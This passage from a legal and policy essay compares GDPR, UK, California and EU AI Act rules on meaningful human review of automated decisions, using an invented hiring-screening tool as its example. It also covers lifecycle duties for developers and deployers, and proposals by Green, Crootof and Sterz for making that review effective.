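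The duty comes from a 1976 case about grammar schools. The newly elected council in Tameside, in north-west England, dropped its predecessor's plan to abolish selective schools. The education secretary ordered it to carry out the plan because teachers were threatening not to cooperate with selection, and he doubted that the council could select pupils in time without them. But he had never established whether it could. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, set out two questions that courts still use: whether the decision-maker asked himself the right question, and whether he took reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

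Samiul Huq argues that an official who relies substantially on an AI recommendation needs information about the tool as well as the case. The authority should ask whether the tool is suitable and reliable, and should find out more the more it relies on the tool. It can't avoid this duty by having an official sign the decision, because the duty concerns the basis on which the official signed.

The duty is fairly weak, though, because the authority chooses what inquiries to make, and a court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought them sufficient. The administrative lawyer Paul Craig questions whether that standard is strict enough for AI. Samiul Huq thinks it is, because information about a tool's reliability can become essential to a rational decision. He is probably right about a council that never asked whether anyone had tested its fraud-detection software, but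 a council that read the vendor's test report and found it reassuring might well win in court. Private employers generally have no such duty.

### California's two tests

California's privacy regulations, which apply to automated decisions from 1 January 2027, define human involvement more precisely. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover technology that substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must:

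1. know how to interpret and use the output;
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If the reviewer meets all three conditions, these rules on automated decisions don't apply. If she doesn't, the business must notify people before it uses the tool and explain the tool's decisions on request. It must also offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to someone who can overturn the result. Small companies are mostly exempt, since the privacy law covers only businesses with revenue above roughly $28 million, or with large-scale or lucrative dealings in personal data.

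The law also makes an exception for employers, who don't have to offer the opt-out or the appeal if they use the tool solely to assess ability to do the job and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The applicant with 41 points might therefore get an explanation but no appeal. She could argue that a tool that marks people down for caring for a parent doesn't measure ability, but she would have to find someone willing to consider that argument.

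California has a different test for disciplining and dismissing workers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It does not cover hiring. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) explains the rules, drawing on law firms' analyses. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the output with other information, such as personnel records, managers' evaluations or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. If the employer does use the output, the worker gets a written notice that a system was involved and that a human corroborated its output.

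SB 947 requires somebody to look for other evidence before the employer acts on a system's output, so a supervisor's unused power to override that output would not satisfy it. Amazon's warehouse in Baltimore illustrates the difference. The site had about 2,500 full-time staff, and about 300 employees lost their jobs there for inefficiency in just over a year. In 2018 a lawyer for the company told the US labour board that its productivity system generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that an automatic system dismissed people and said that supervisors could override it.

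The reviewer might still rely on records that the same software compiled, which would corroborate very little. Enforcement is also modest, with penalties of up to $500 per violation and no right for workers to sue under the law. Only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it. An earlier bill, SB 7, would have required employers to tell workers beforehand which systems they used in decisions about them, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Under SB 947, workers learn about the system only after it has affected them.

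### The tests compared

The EU and UK versions of the GDPR both require organisations to be able to show that they comply with its data protection principles. The other laws place less of the burden of proof on the organisation.

| Rule | Trigger | What the reviewer must know | What the reviewer must be able to do | Who must prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision based solely on automated processing, including a score on which a lender draws strongly | The relevant data, according to the guidelines | Change the decision | The organisation, under its general duty to demonstrate compliance |
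| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The system's logic, limitations and risks, according to the draft guidance | Assess each case before the decision takes effect, and alter the result | The organisation, under the same general duty; the draft guidance also expects a record of the human's involvement |
| *Tameside* duty | A public authority's decision, including one that AI influences | Whether the tool is suitable and reliable, on Samiul Huq's argument | Make reasonable inquiries before deciding | The person who challenges the decision |
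| California privacy regulations | A significant decision without human involvement | How to interpret and use the output | Analyse the output and other relevant information, and change the decision | The three-part test doesn't say |
| California SB 947 | Discipline or dismissal that relies primarily on an automated system | Supporting information from other sources | Corroborate the output or reject it | The employer must corroborate the output, but public officials must bring the case |

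### A recruiter with a hundred lists

Suppose the tool sorts the 10,000 applicants into 100 lists of 100 and marks the top five on each list for interview. The recruiter glances at each list for 30 seconds and approves it. She finishes in 50 minutes, having rejected 9,500 people, including the applicant with 41 points.

In the EU, the recruiter's approval is almost certainly a token gesture, so the rejections are solely automated. SCHUFA supports this conclusion, because the ranking determined every outcome. The employer needs an exception, probably contractual necessity, and must let the applicant put her case to a person. The recruiter's approval also fails the ICO's draft of the British test, because she did not consider any applicant's data. In Britain, the employer needs no exception unless it used sensitive data, but it has broken the law if it treated the recruiter's approval as meaningful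 and offered no safeguards.

Under California's privacy regulations, she fails the second condition because she hasn't analysed anything, even if she knows what the scores mean and has full authority to change the lists. The hiring exception may still deny the applicant an appeal. SB 947 doesn't apply to her, but if the lists named employees to dismiss, it would require her to find supporting information about each of them, which nobody can do in 30 seconds. The *Tameside* duty would matter only if a public authority used such lists, for example to allocate housing. The authority would then have to show some basis for trusting the ranking, however long the official spent on each list.

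None of these laws sets a minimum time for review. Spending thirty seconds on a list is strong evidence that no real review took place, but it isn't itself a violation. The case is harder if a recruiter spends five minutes on every file, thinks about it, and still always agrees with the tool. She would probably pass California's three-part test, which concerns what the reviewer knows and does, but she might fail under SCHUFA, which concerns how far the score determines the outcome. The SCHUFA judgment gives no method for telling whether she agrees because the tool is good or because she defers to it.

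### What a nominal human is worth

Ben Wagner, then a researcher in Vienna, called this problem "quasi-automation" in 2019. SmarterArticles quotes his warning that rules for purely automated decisions don't apply if people rubber-stamp the results. Courts and regulators have since narrowed that loophole, but the incentive to use it remains.

The employer has three options. It can admit that the tool decides and, in Britain, offer everyone the four safeguards, which would take about 240 hours of staff time, as already estimated for appeals. It can have someone consider every application, which takes more than 800 hours. Or it can pay the recruiter for 50 minutes and say that a human made the decisions. The third option is unlawful under the tests above, but if nobody checks, it costs far less than the other two.

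Falsely claiming that a human decided also makes checks less likely. An employer that does this won't send applicants the information required for solely automated decisions, so few applicants will suspect anything. Uber's drivers could at least see that their accounts had stopped working, and it still took 171 of them, a human rights organisation and two regulators to produce the fine.

A stricter definition of "meaningful" makes it riskier for employers to fake human involvement, but they still benefit from doing so. Even under a stricter definition, if a competent recruiter considers an application and rejects it by mistake, the applicant has no right under Article 22C to contest the decision. She would have that right if the rejection were wholly automated.

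Legislators can avoid much of this by making the duties depend on the tool's influence or type. SB 947 applies when an employer relies primarily on a system, Colorado's new law when a system materially influences a decision, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act when a system is high-risk. Adding a signature doesn't remove any of these duties. Employers will instead be tempted to say that the score was only one factor among many. That claim is easier to test, because an inspector can compare the scores with the list of people who got interviews. If the tool had marked all 500 of them, the employer would need to explain how other factors affected the choice.

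## The case for duties across a system's life

By the time a recruiter reviews an applicant's score, the developer has already chosen the training data and the employer has chosen the cut-off. Supporters of lifecycle duties want the law to concentrate on those earlier choices and on what the developer and the employer do once they have results.

### Errors that begin with the design

The career-gap penalty comes from the developer's training data, and the recruiter may not know it exists. She would have to guess why a score was low and overrule it, one file at a time. The developer could remove the penalty once, and every employer that uses the tool would benefit.

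In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) argues that when public agencies use algorithms, errors and injustices typically come from things that front-line staff barely control, such as the system's design and the political goals behind its adoption. This claim is a judgment, since he doesn't count errors by cause.

One of Green's examples is a Black man in Detroit whom police arrested after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed the people operating it, and so did the police chief, who spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, so officers using it properly would have to reject 24 of every 25 matches. Green holds the chief and the vendors mainly responsible, because they chose a poorly tested tool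 with low accuracy on Black faces for the American city with the largest share of Black residents. The officers share some blame, though. Green calls the match clearly incorrect, so a careful look would have spared this man an arrest, even if it would not have protected the next person the system wrongly matched.

### A pattern that one recruiter can't see

Other errors look like bad luck when they turn up one at a time. In this invented example, the tool scores 500 of the 10,000 applicants wrongly. An ethnic minority makes up 1,000 of the applicants and accounts for 120 of the errors. A recruiter looks at 40 randomly picked applications a day.

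| | Applicants | Wrongly scored | Error rate | Recruiter sees per day | Wrong scores among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 1,000 | 120 | 12% | 4 | about 0.5 |
| Everyone else | 9,000 | 380 | about 4% | 36 | about 1.5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 40 | 2 |

On three days in five, the tool correctly scores all four minority applicants she sees. Even if she spots every error, three-quarters of them involve other applicants, so she will probably think the tool is a bit unreliable rather than unfair. After a week, there would typically be two or three errors among 20 minority applicants and seven or eight among the other 180, a difference in rates that could easily be chance. In the full set of 10,000, the difference between the two error rates is more than ten times what chance would typically produce.

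She could keep a tally and might see the pattern after a month or so, but then she would be pooling data too, and she would need to know which scores were wrong. The employer could find that out by having experienced recruiters re-score 1,000 randomly chosen applications without seeing the tool's results. At five minutes each, this would take about 83 hours, a tenth of the time needed to read every application, and would probably reveal a gap this wide. Re-scoring 300 applications from the minority and 300 from everyone else would work even better and take 50 hours. This kind of test also relies on human judgment, but it doesn't require a person to take part in each decision.

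The employer also needs to know who belongs to the minority, and EU law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. The AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extended this permission to deployers, where strictly necessary and with safeguards, because their own actions can also cause bias.

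Pooled data have the opposite weakness, because they can hide an error that affects one person. Suppose the employer's software attaches a stranger's CV to one applicant's name. The overall error rate rises from 5.00% to 5.01%, which no comparison of averages will detect. A recruiter who opened the file would probably notice the wrong name on the CV within seconds, and so would the applicant if anyone showed it to her. Even if a test revealed a general filing fault, someone would have to check individual records to find the people it had harmed.

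### Tools that change after release

A tool can pass every test before release and still go wrong later. The European Commission's *Recital 155*, a paragraph of the AI Act's preamble, lists continued learning after release as one reason to monitor AI systems. If the screening tool retrains every year on the people the employer hired, it learns from its own choices. If it rejects people with career gaps, the next year's data will contain even fewer of them and no evidence that those it rejected would have done well.

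Tools that don't keep learning can also get worse. One trained on CVs people wrote themselves may score differently once most applicants use a chatbot to write theirs. The developer may also replace the language model inside the product, so that the same CV scores 41 in March and 58 in April. A recruiter who had worked out by February which scores to distrust would then be relying on outdated experience.

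This is a good argument for continuing to check a tool after it is certified, but a weaker one against requiring human reviewers. They may be the first to notice a failure, such as every nurse's score suddenly dropping to zero.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green's case against relying on reviewers starts from 41 documents about human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty-three were laws or bills and eight were policy guidance. The other ten concerned controversial American risk-assessment tools for criminal justice and child protection. He sorted the documents by what they ask of the human:

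- Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as the GDPR does.
- Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for instance, has a human make the final decision where the impact is high.
- Seven want human input to be "meaningful", as a Washington State law does for facial recognition.

Green's first objection is that hardly any of these policies rest on evidence that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Restrictions on solely automated decisions do not cover many of the cases that cause public outcry, because a person already makes the final decision in those cases. In other cases, agencies can avoid the restrictions by adding a nominal reviewer. Citing a large body of research, he argues that officials who have discretion tend to overrule algorithms at the wrong times. Requiring "meaningful" input helps little. None of the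 seven documents defined the term precisely, though Britain's draft guidance and California's three-part test have since tried to. Explanations of a score can also increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

He also thinks the task itself is nearly impossible. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own. This argument is convincing if the staff and the algorithm work from the same data, but less convincing if, for example, a recruiter can call an applicant to ask about a two-year gap in their work history.

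Green's second objection is that human review makes a bad tool look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion over sentences. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. If the score may not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough. Oversight also shifts blame to the operators, as in Detroit, while agency leaders and vendors get the credit for successes. Better reviewers wouldn't solve this, because if a use of facial recognition is unjust however accurate it gets, a competent reviewer only makes it harder to oppose.

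Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. In the first, an agency that wants to use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions must justify it in writing. He would ban some uses. For the rest, the agency considers how much individual discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in rigorous and transparent tests. Software can do most of the work if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. People should decide alone if discretion matters and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In cases between these, people decide by default and use the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

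Green would also require an agency that wants people and software to work together to show that they can. Developers would test the combination with lay volunteers and then with practitioners in a laboratory. The agency would keep monitoring it once it was in use, for instance by checking staff overrides for racial disparities. Green argues that everyone should assume an agency's human oversight doesn't work unless the agency produces evidence that it does.

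In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and may not use the algorithm until the public or an elected body approves. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. A department must publish a report on the technology, which the council discusses at an open meeting. State and federal agencies could follow the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and justifies its final version in light of those comments.

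This process would probably stop a city council from buying the screening tool for its own vacancies, because choosing whom to interview takes some discretion and a tool that marks people down for looking after a parent isn't trustworthy. The council would have to keep reading applications itself or demand a better tool. A reviewer who can overrule the tool's scores usually has no power to refuse the purchase.

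The second stage suits private employers poorly because they have no voters to ask. It might not work perfectly for councils either, since councillors can approve a bad tool that promises savings, and Green admits that involving the public properly remains an open problem. His complaint about false security also applies to paperwork, since a buyer who sees a CE mark on the tool may ask as few questions as one who hears that a human checks every decision.

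### What the developer must do before release

The AI Act requires the developers and deployers of high-risk systems to produce evidence, though it doesn't require a public vote. These duties will apply to hiring tools from December 2027, after a postponement described in National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 9 of the EU AI Act, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers to manage risks throughout a system's life. They must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when deployers use the system as intended and when they misuse it in predictable ways. Developers must then remove each risk through design as far as technically feasible, control the risks they can't remove, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

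The developer of the screening tool should ask who has career gaps. It would find many parents and carers, and it should remove the penalty for gaps instead of leaving recruiters to spot it. It should also expect employers to treat the score as a cut-off, even if the manual describes it as advisory, because this misuse is easy to foresee.

Before release, the developer must test the tool against measures and thresholds it set in advance. If the developer had limited each group's error rate to double everyone else's, the tool in the invented example would fail, because the minority's 12% is nearly three times the rate for the rest. But the developer chooses the threshold and makes the first judgment about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a lenient developer could allow a ratio of three and the same tool would pass.

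According to the European Commission's *Article 10* page, training and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative", as free of errors as possible, and suited to the setting in which customers will use the system. A hiring tool trained on past hires who rarely had career gaps, for example, has a poor basis for judging applicants who do. The developer must also look for and correct likely biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as happens if the tool retrains on its own choices. It makes sense to give the developer this job because employers rarely see the training data.

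Nathalie Smuha's introductory note to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* lists further duties, and each has some use in the hiring case:

- Technical documentation records how the tool calculates scores and how the developer tested it, so an inspector could find the career-gap penalty there.
- Automatic logs show when the tool scored the applicant, which helps anyone who later tries to reconstruct what happened.
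- Information for deployers should warn the employer if the tool does worse on people with unusual careers.
- The system must be accurate, robust and secure, so a developer can't simply disclose that its scores are poor and sell them anyway.
- Registration in an EU database makes the tool's existence public.

The developer also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures and named responsibilities for all this work. Without one, the engineer who knew about the career-gap problem might leave and take the knowledge with her.

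Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, translate such duties into specific checks, because organisations struggle to turn the law's wording into something they can verify. They distinguish controls, which cover procedures and records, from tests of how the system behaves. For accuracy and robustness, their tests include exposing the system to extreme cases, watching for changes in the incoming data, and checking whether the system's stated confidence matches its performance. Both kinds of check are necessary, because a developer could keep immaculate records of a tool that penalises carers, and only a test would show how much it penalises them.

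Buscemi and colleagues explain that, under the Act, the conformity assessment before sale is either an internal procedure or an assessment by an outside organisation called a notified body. Developers of hiring tools use the internal procedure, so the company that built the career-gap penalty into its tool also certifies that the tool complies.

### What the employer must do in use

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the employer, as deployer, must follow the developer's instructions and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative. If its online form cuts off every CV after two pages and loses the applicant's note about her parent, the employer is at fault even if the tool is good.

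The employer must also monitor the tool. If the employer has reason to think that using the tool as instructed endangers people's rights, it must tell the developer or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and stop using the tool. An employer that found the 12% error rate would probably have to do this. A recruiter working through 40 files a day can correct a few of those errors, but she rarely has the power to stop the tool's use.

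Employers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. An applicant who first asks questions after eight months may find that the logs about her have been deleted.

Employers must also tell applicants when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them, which deals with one obstacle to an appeal. The duty applies even if a recruiter considers every file, so an employer can't avoid it by adding a human, as it can with the British safeguards. But an applicant who learns that software scored her still doesn't know why she got 41. Before using such a system at the workplace, employers must also inform the affected workers and their representatives, though the Act gives the representatives no veto.

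Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, some deployers must complete a fundamental-rights impact assessment before they start using an AI system. They describe how, how often and for how long they will use the system, which groups it may affect and what harm those groups may suffer. They also explain how human oversight will work and what they will do if things go wrong, including how people can complain. They send the results to the authority and update the assessment when circumstances change.

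This duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. A city council that used the screening tool would have to do an assessment. An ordinary company would not, though it might still have to do a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 is only a minimum, so national authorities may scrutinise public bodies more rigorously, whereas developers' duties are the same across the EU. The exemption for ordinary employers is hard to reconcile with the argument from aggregate errors, because a company with 10,000 applicants can produce the same pattern as a council with 10,000.

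### Monitoring and incident reports

Once the tool is in use, the developer must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan.

The developer can often see more than any single customer. An employer with 300 applicants, 30 of them from the minority in the invented example, would expect three or four wrong scores in that group and 11 or 12 among everyone else, too few to prove much about a difference between the groups. A developer with 100 such customers could pool 30,000 applications, but it would need their cooperation, and employers may hesitate to hand over records about people they turned down.

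Developers must also report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or within two days if the infringement is widespread across member states (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). They must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. They must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

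Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would require reports only of breaches that interfere significantly with those rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The system counts as a cause even if the employer makes the final choice, as long as the employer pursues only the applications the system did not exclude.

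On this reading, the 120 wrong scores in one minority might well be reportable. The rejection of the applicant with 41 points would not be reportable on its own. Her case and the 200 others might together qualify if most of those affected were women, since the penalty would then work mainly against one sex. But the developer decides first whether it has an incident to report, and it may not have looked for one. The person whose CV the employer misfiled won't appear in any report.

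### Planned changes, as with medical devices

If every update needs a new assessment, a developer may put off repairing a tool. Under American law, makers of medical devices that use AI have been able to avoid this problem since 2022 by asking the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes what the maker intends to change, how it will test each change and what risks the changes may bring. A maker that keeps to the plan can update the device without a new application.

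The AI Act has a similar rule for systems that keep learning after release. Changes that the developer planned and documented at the first conformity assessment don't count as a substantial modification, so they don't trigger a new assessment. The screening tool's developer could plan to retrain it every year, provided that no group's error rate rises above a stated limit. But the American regulator examines a device maker's plan, whereas the developer of a hiring tool approves its own plan.

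Medical-device rules also cover more user errors. The European Commission notes in its draft that the EU's definition of a device incident includes errors caused by the device's ergonomic features. For AI systems, the draft would exclude incidents that result from users' unexpected errors. If a confusing screen led the recruiter to reject the wrong person, the hiring tool's developer might call it the recruiter's mistake, whereas a device maker would have to treat such an error as an incident. The developer would have a weak excuse if the confusion was easy to foresee, because the draft covers foreseeable misuse.

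Monitoring works better in medicine than in hiring, because a hospital often finds out whether a diagnosis was right, while an employer does not learn how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

### The objection from cost

In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the law scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo complains of overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. Developers may have to reconcile assessments under several EU laws for one product, and few notified bodies can carry out all of them. She thinks postponing the duties does not solve these problems. In her abstract for the University of Oslo talk *The EU Draft AI Act* (2022), she had already warned that the risk categories were imprecise, that some requirements were hard to meet and that the law overlapped with others. She also warned that the draft did not properly safeguard the people AI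 affects, so she is not asking for weaker rights. She thinks rules this complicated get applied inconsistently and favour companies with "enough lawyers, money and time".

*€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, a Parliament Magazine opinion piece criticizing the Act's costs, says a company with 50 workers that makes AI for industrial products would pay between €320,000 and €600,000 at first and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. The cost for a hiring tool could be quite different.

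Even at face value, the initial cost is €3,200 to €6,000 per customer for a developer with 100 customers. A single employer would pay a recruiter about €25,000 to read 10,000 applications, assuming €30 an hour, and would have to pay again in the next hiring round. But a developer with only five customers would need to recover at least €64,000 from each. Lifecycle duties therefore cost a large supplier little per decision but could ruin a small one, which supports Raposo's point about who benefits from complexity.

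EU legislators partly agree with her. In the preamble to the July amendments, they concede that the burden was "heavier than expected" and blame delays in preparing standards and national authorities. The amendments extend some of the relief for small companies to slightly larger ones. They also replace the duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their learning.

Defenders of the Act reply that its critics leave out the harms of AI. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, wanted to pause the Act "until we better understand the drawbacks". Bieker and Nolan, writing in Verfassungsblog (2026), point out that he meant the drawbacks of regulation, not those of high-risk AI. A fair assessment would include the interviews that the applicant and 200 others lost. Nobody currently records these lost interviews, which is part of the case for requiring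 someone to monitor them.

Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Deregulatory Turn Puts the AI Act at Risk* argues, in response to concerns about duplication, that the Act already explains how its duties fit with other laws. Article 27, for example, lets a deployer rely on its data protection impact assessment for whatever that assessment covers. This is a reasonable reply about overlap with the GDPR, but a weaker one for developers whose products fall under several safety regimes.

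*Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* accepts that the Act regulates too much in some areas and too little in others, but argues that authorities can fix this through implementation. Hiring may show both faults. Even a small developer of hiring software must maintain a quality management system, although the Act scales it to the company's size. Yet a private employer with 10,000 applicants doesn't have to assess the effect on their fundamental rights. Authorities can keep the developer's paperwork light, but probably only legislators can extend the assessment duty in Article 27 to the employer.

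Raposo praises one of the recent amendments, a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, because it addresses a specific and demonstrable problem. Legislators could write an equally narrow rule for hiring, such as a ban on deducting points for time spent caring for a relative. Such a rule would cost little to follow and would help the applicant with 41 points more directly than a quality management system. But legislators cannot ban the penalty until somebody discovers it, and a developer has little reason to pay for the search unless the law requires it.

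## The case for requiring both

Michigan once let software accuse people of unemployment fraud with no human involved. The system, MIDAS, flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often didn't check, and took money from the wages and tax refunds of people who didn't reply. A later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. When a human reviewer took part, 44% were wrong, according to Crootof and colleagues. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud finding.

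The two figures don't come from a controlled comparison, since staff may have reviewed different kinds of cases. If we take them at face value, the reviewers helped a great deal but still let through a false accusation nearly half the time. This suggests a third position, that human oversight is worth requiring only as a designed and tested part of a system whose developer and deployer have wider duties. No reviewer can make up for a tool as bad as Michigan's, and testing won't reveal the stranger's CV filed under one applicant's name. The law shouldn't count a reviewer as a safeguard if nobody can make her effective.

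### Naming the reviewer's job

Crootof, Kaminski and Price think legislators often fall into the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Legislators who think this way see that software is rigid and people are flexible, so they add a person to supply the flexibility. But the combination can just as easily have the weaknesses of both. The person slows the software down and brings in her own biases, while the software works too fast for her to use her judgment.

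In 2017 the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, killing ten sailors. The captain distrusted a new and error-prone navigation system, so he ran it in manual mode. He didn't know that this removed safeguards and let different helmsmen take over the steering without realising it. A display showed which station was steering, but in type so small that neither helmsman noticed. The captain's distrust, which sounds like a healthy attitude in a supervisor, had made things worse. The Navy charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* likewise concludes that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control.

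Crootof and colleagues want legislators to say what the person is there to do. They distinguish nine roles, which one person can combine:

| Role | Purpose | In the hiring case |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix results that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the case | Reinstate the applicant with 41 points |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Halt all rejections if every nurse scores zero |
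| Justificatory | Give reasons people can accept | Explain the 41 points |
| Dignitary | Treat the affected person as a person | Read her application before rejecting her |
| Accountability | Bear responsibility | Answer for the rejection |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about automation | Appear in the employer's AI policy |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Hold rejections for a week |
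| Warm body | Keep a human in a job | Save the recruiter's post |
| Interface | Connect people with the system | Telephone applicants with their results |

Each role requires different powers. A recruiter who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who only explains results needs to understand the score but not to change it. If the law requires only "a human", the employer can hire someone for the cheapest role on the list and claim credit for the most valuable one.

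Their other two recommendations are to consider the context, including who the reviewer is and what her employer rewards, and to regulate the person and the machine as one system. American railway rules already regulate the two together in great detail. Designers of automatic braking systems must keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, tell her promptly what the system is doing and why, and use no more than seven colours on the display. Nuclear regulators have a 563-page guide to control-room interfaces, prompted by the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Makers of some medical devices must test whether the intended users can operate them effectively.

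A similar rule for hiring would make the developer test its screening tool with real recruiters, working at the pace employers expect. It would be harder to write, because an unfair rejection is usually less obvious than a train crash. Crootof and colleagues accept that such heavy regulation may be less justified where no lives are at stake, and that other safeguards will sometimes do more good than a human in the loop.

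### Article 14, clause by clause

Among current laws, the EU AI Act probably comes closest to the third position. The first paragraph of *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

The second gives the purpose of oversight, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, under both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It mentions in particular risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, so oversight is meant as a backstop for risks that the developer's own measures don't remove.

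The third paragraph requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, and divides the measures into two kinds. The developer builds the first kind into the product where technically feasible, such as a screen that shows which parts of a CV lowered the score. The developer identifies the second kind for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of scores just below the cut-off. The Act accepts either kind or both, so a developer could try to leave most of the oversight to deployers.

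Under the fourth paragraph, the developer must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system in a given case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
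5. intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

In the hiring case, the recruiter should know that the tool's training data included few people with career gaps. She should be able to reinstate the applicant and, if the tool is failing more widely, stop the midnight rejections.

The fifth paragraph applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. Separate verification can greatly reduce errors. Suppose a checker wrongly confirms one false match in five. At the error rate Detroit's police chief admitted to, 24 of every 25 matches are false, so one checker would let through about five of the 24. Two checkers who made independent mistakes would let through about one. If the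 second checker simply trusted the first, about five would still get through.

The two-person rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match can do the most damage in those settings. The Act also doesn't require a second checker for hiring tools.

Article 14 applies mainly to developers. Article 26(2), as quoted on the European Commission's page about deployers, requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A junior recruiter who must ask permission before reinstating anyone lacks authority. One who gets nine seconds per file arguably lacks support, though the Act doesn't mention time. Article 26(3) preserves the employer's freedom to organise its own resources when carrying out the developer's measures,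 and an employer short of staff will probably cite it.

### What an effective overseer needs

Neither article defines "effectively". Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a definition based on what someone needs in order to avert a risk. An overseer is effective if and only if she has all of the following:

- *Causal power.* She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An override that nobody acts on is only a "pseudo-option".
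- *Epistemic access.* She knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose a remedy.
- *Self-control.* She can decide on an action and follow through. Someone exhausted, or so bored that her mind can't help wandering, falls short.
- *Fitting intentions.* She wants to reduce the risk. A racist overseer of university admissions might have every other quality and use them to do harm.

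The first three together make a person morally responsible, so Sterz and colleagues sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A recruiter who can't change anything is therefore both a poor safeguard and the wrong person to blame. People seem to sense this. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with a drone crash than overseers who had a choice.

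All five abilities in Article 14 fit the first three conditions. Understanding and interpreting the system give epistemic access, while overriding and stopping it require causal power and self-control. Awareness of automation bias relates to both epistemic access and self-control. Little in the Act directly addresses intentions, although its fines give people a reason to behave well.

Sterz and colleagues also list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight. Five concern the system's design, such as intervention options and understandable output. The other 11 concern the overseer and her working conditions, including training, exhaustion, time pressure and conflicting roles. An employer can influence most of those 11, while the developer can influence few. This is a good argument for imposing duties on both, since a well-designed screen won't help a recruiter who has to review 400 files an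 hour.

Some of the factors can either strengthen or weaken oversight. If the recruiter must justify her decisions, she may pay closer attention. But if she has to file a report only when she overrules the tool, agreeing with it is easier. Crootof and colleagues describe harsher pressure on American doctors, who must consult a risk score before prescribing opioids. The score's maker insists that it doesn't replace a doctor's diagnosis, yet a doctor who ignores a high score risks prosecution. Recruiters face a milder conflict, because their oversight role may require them to invite someone who looks weaker on paper, while a manager may judge them by the quality of the people they invite.

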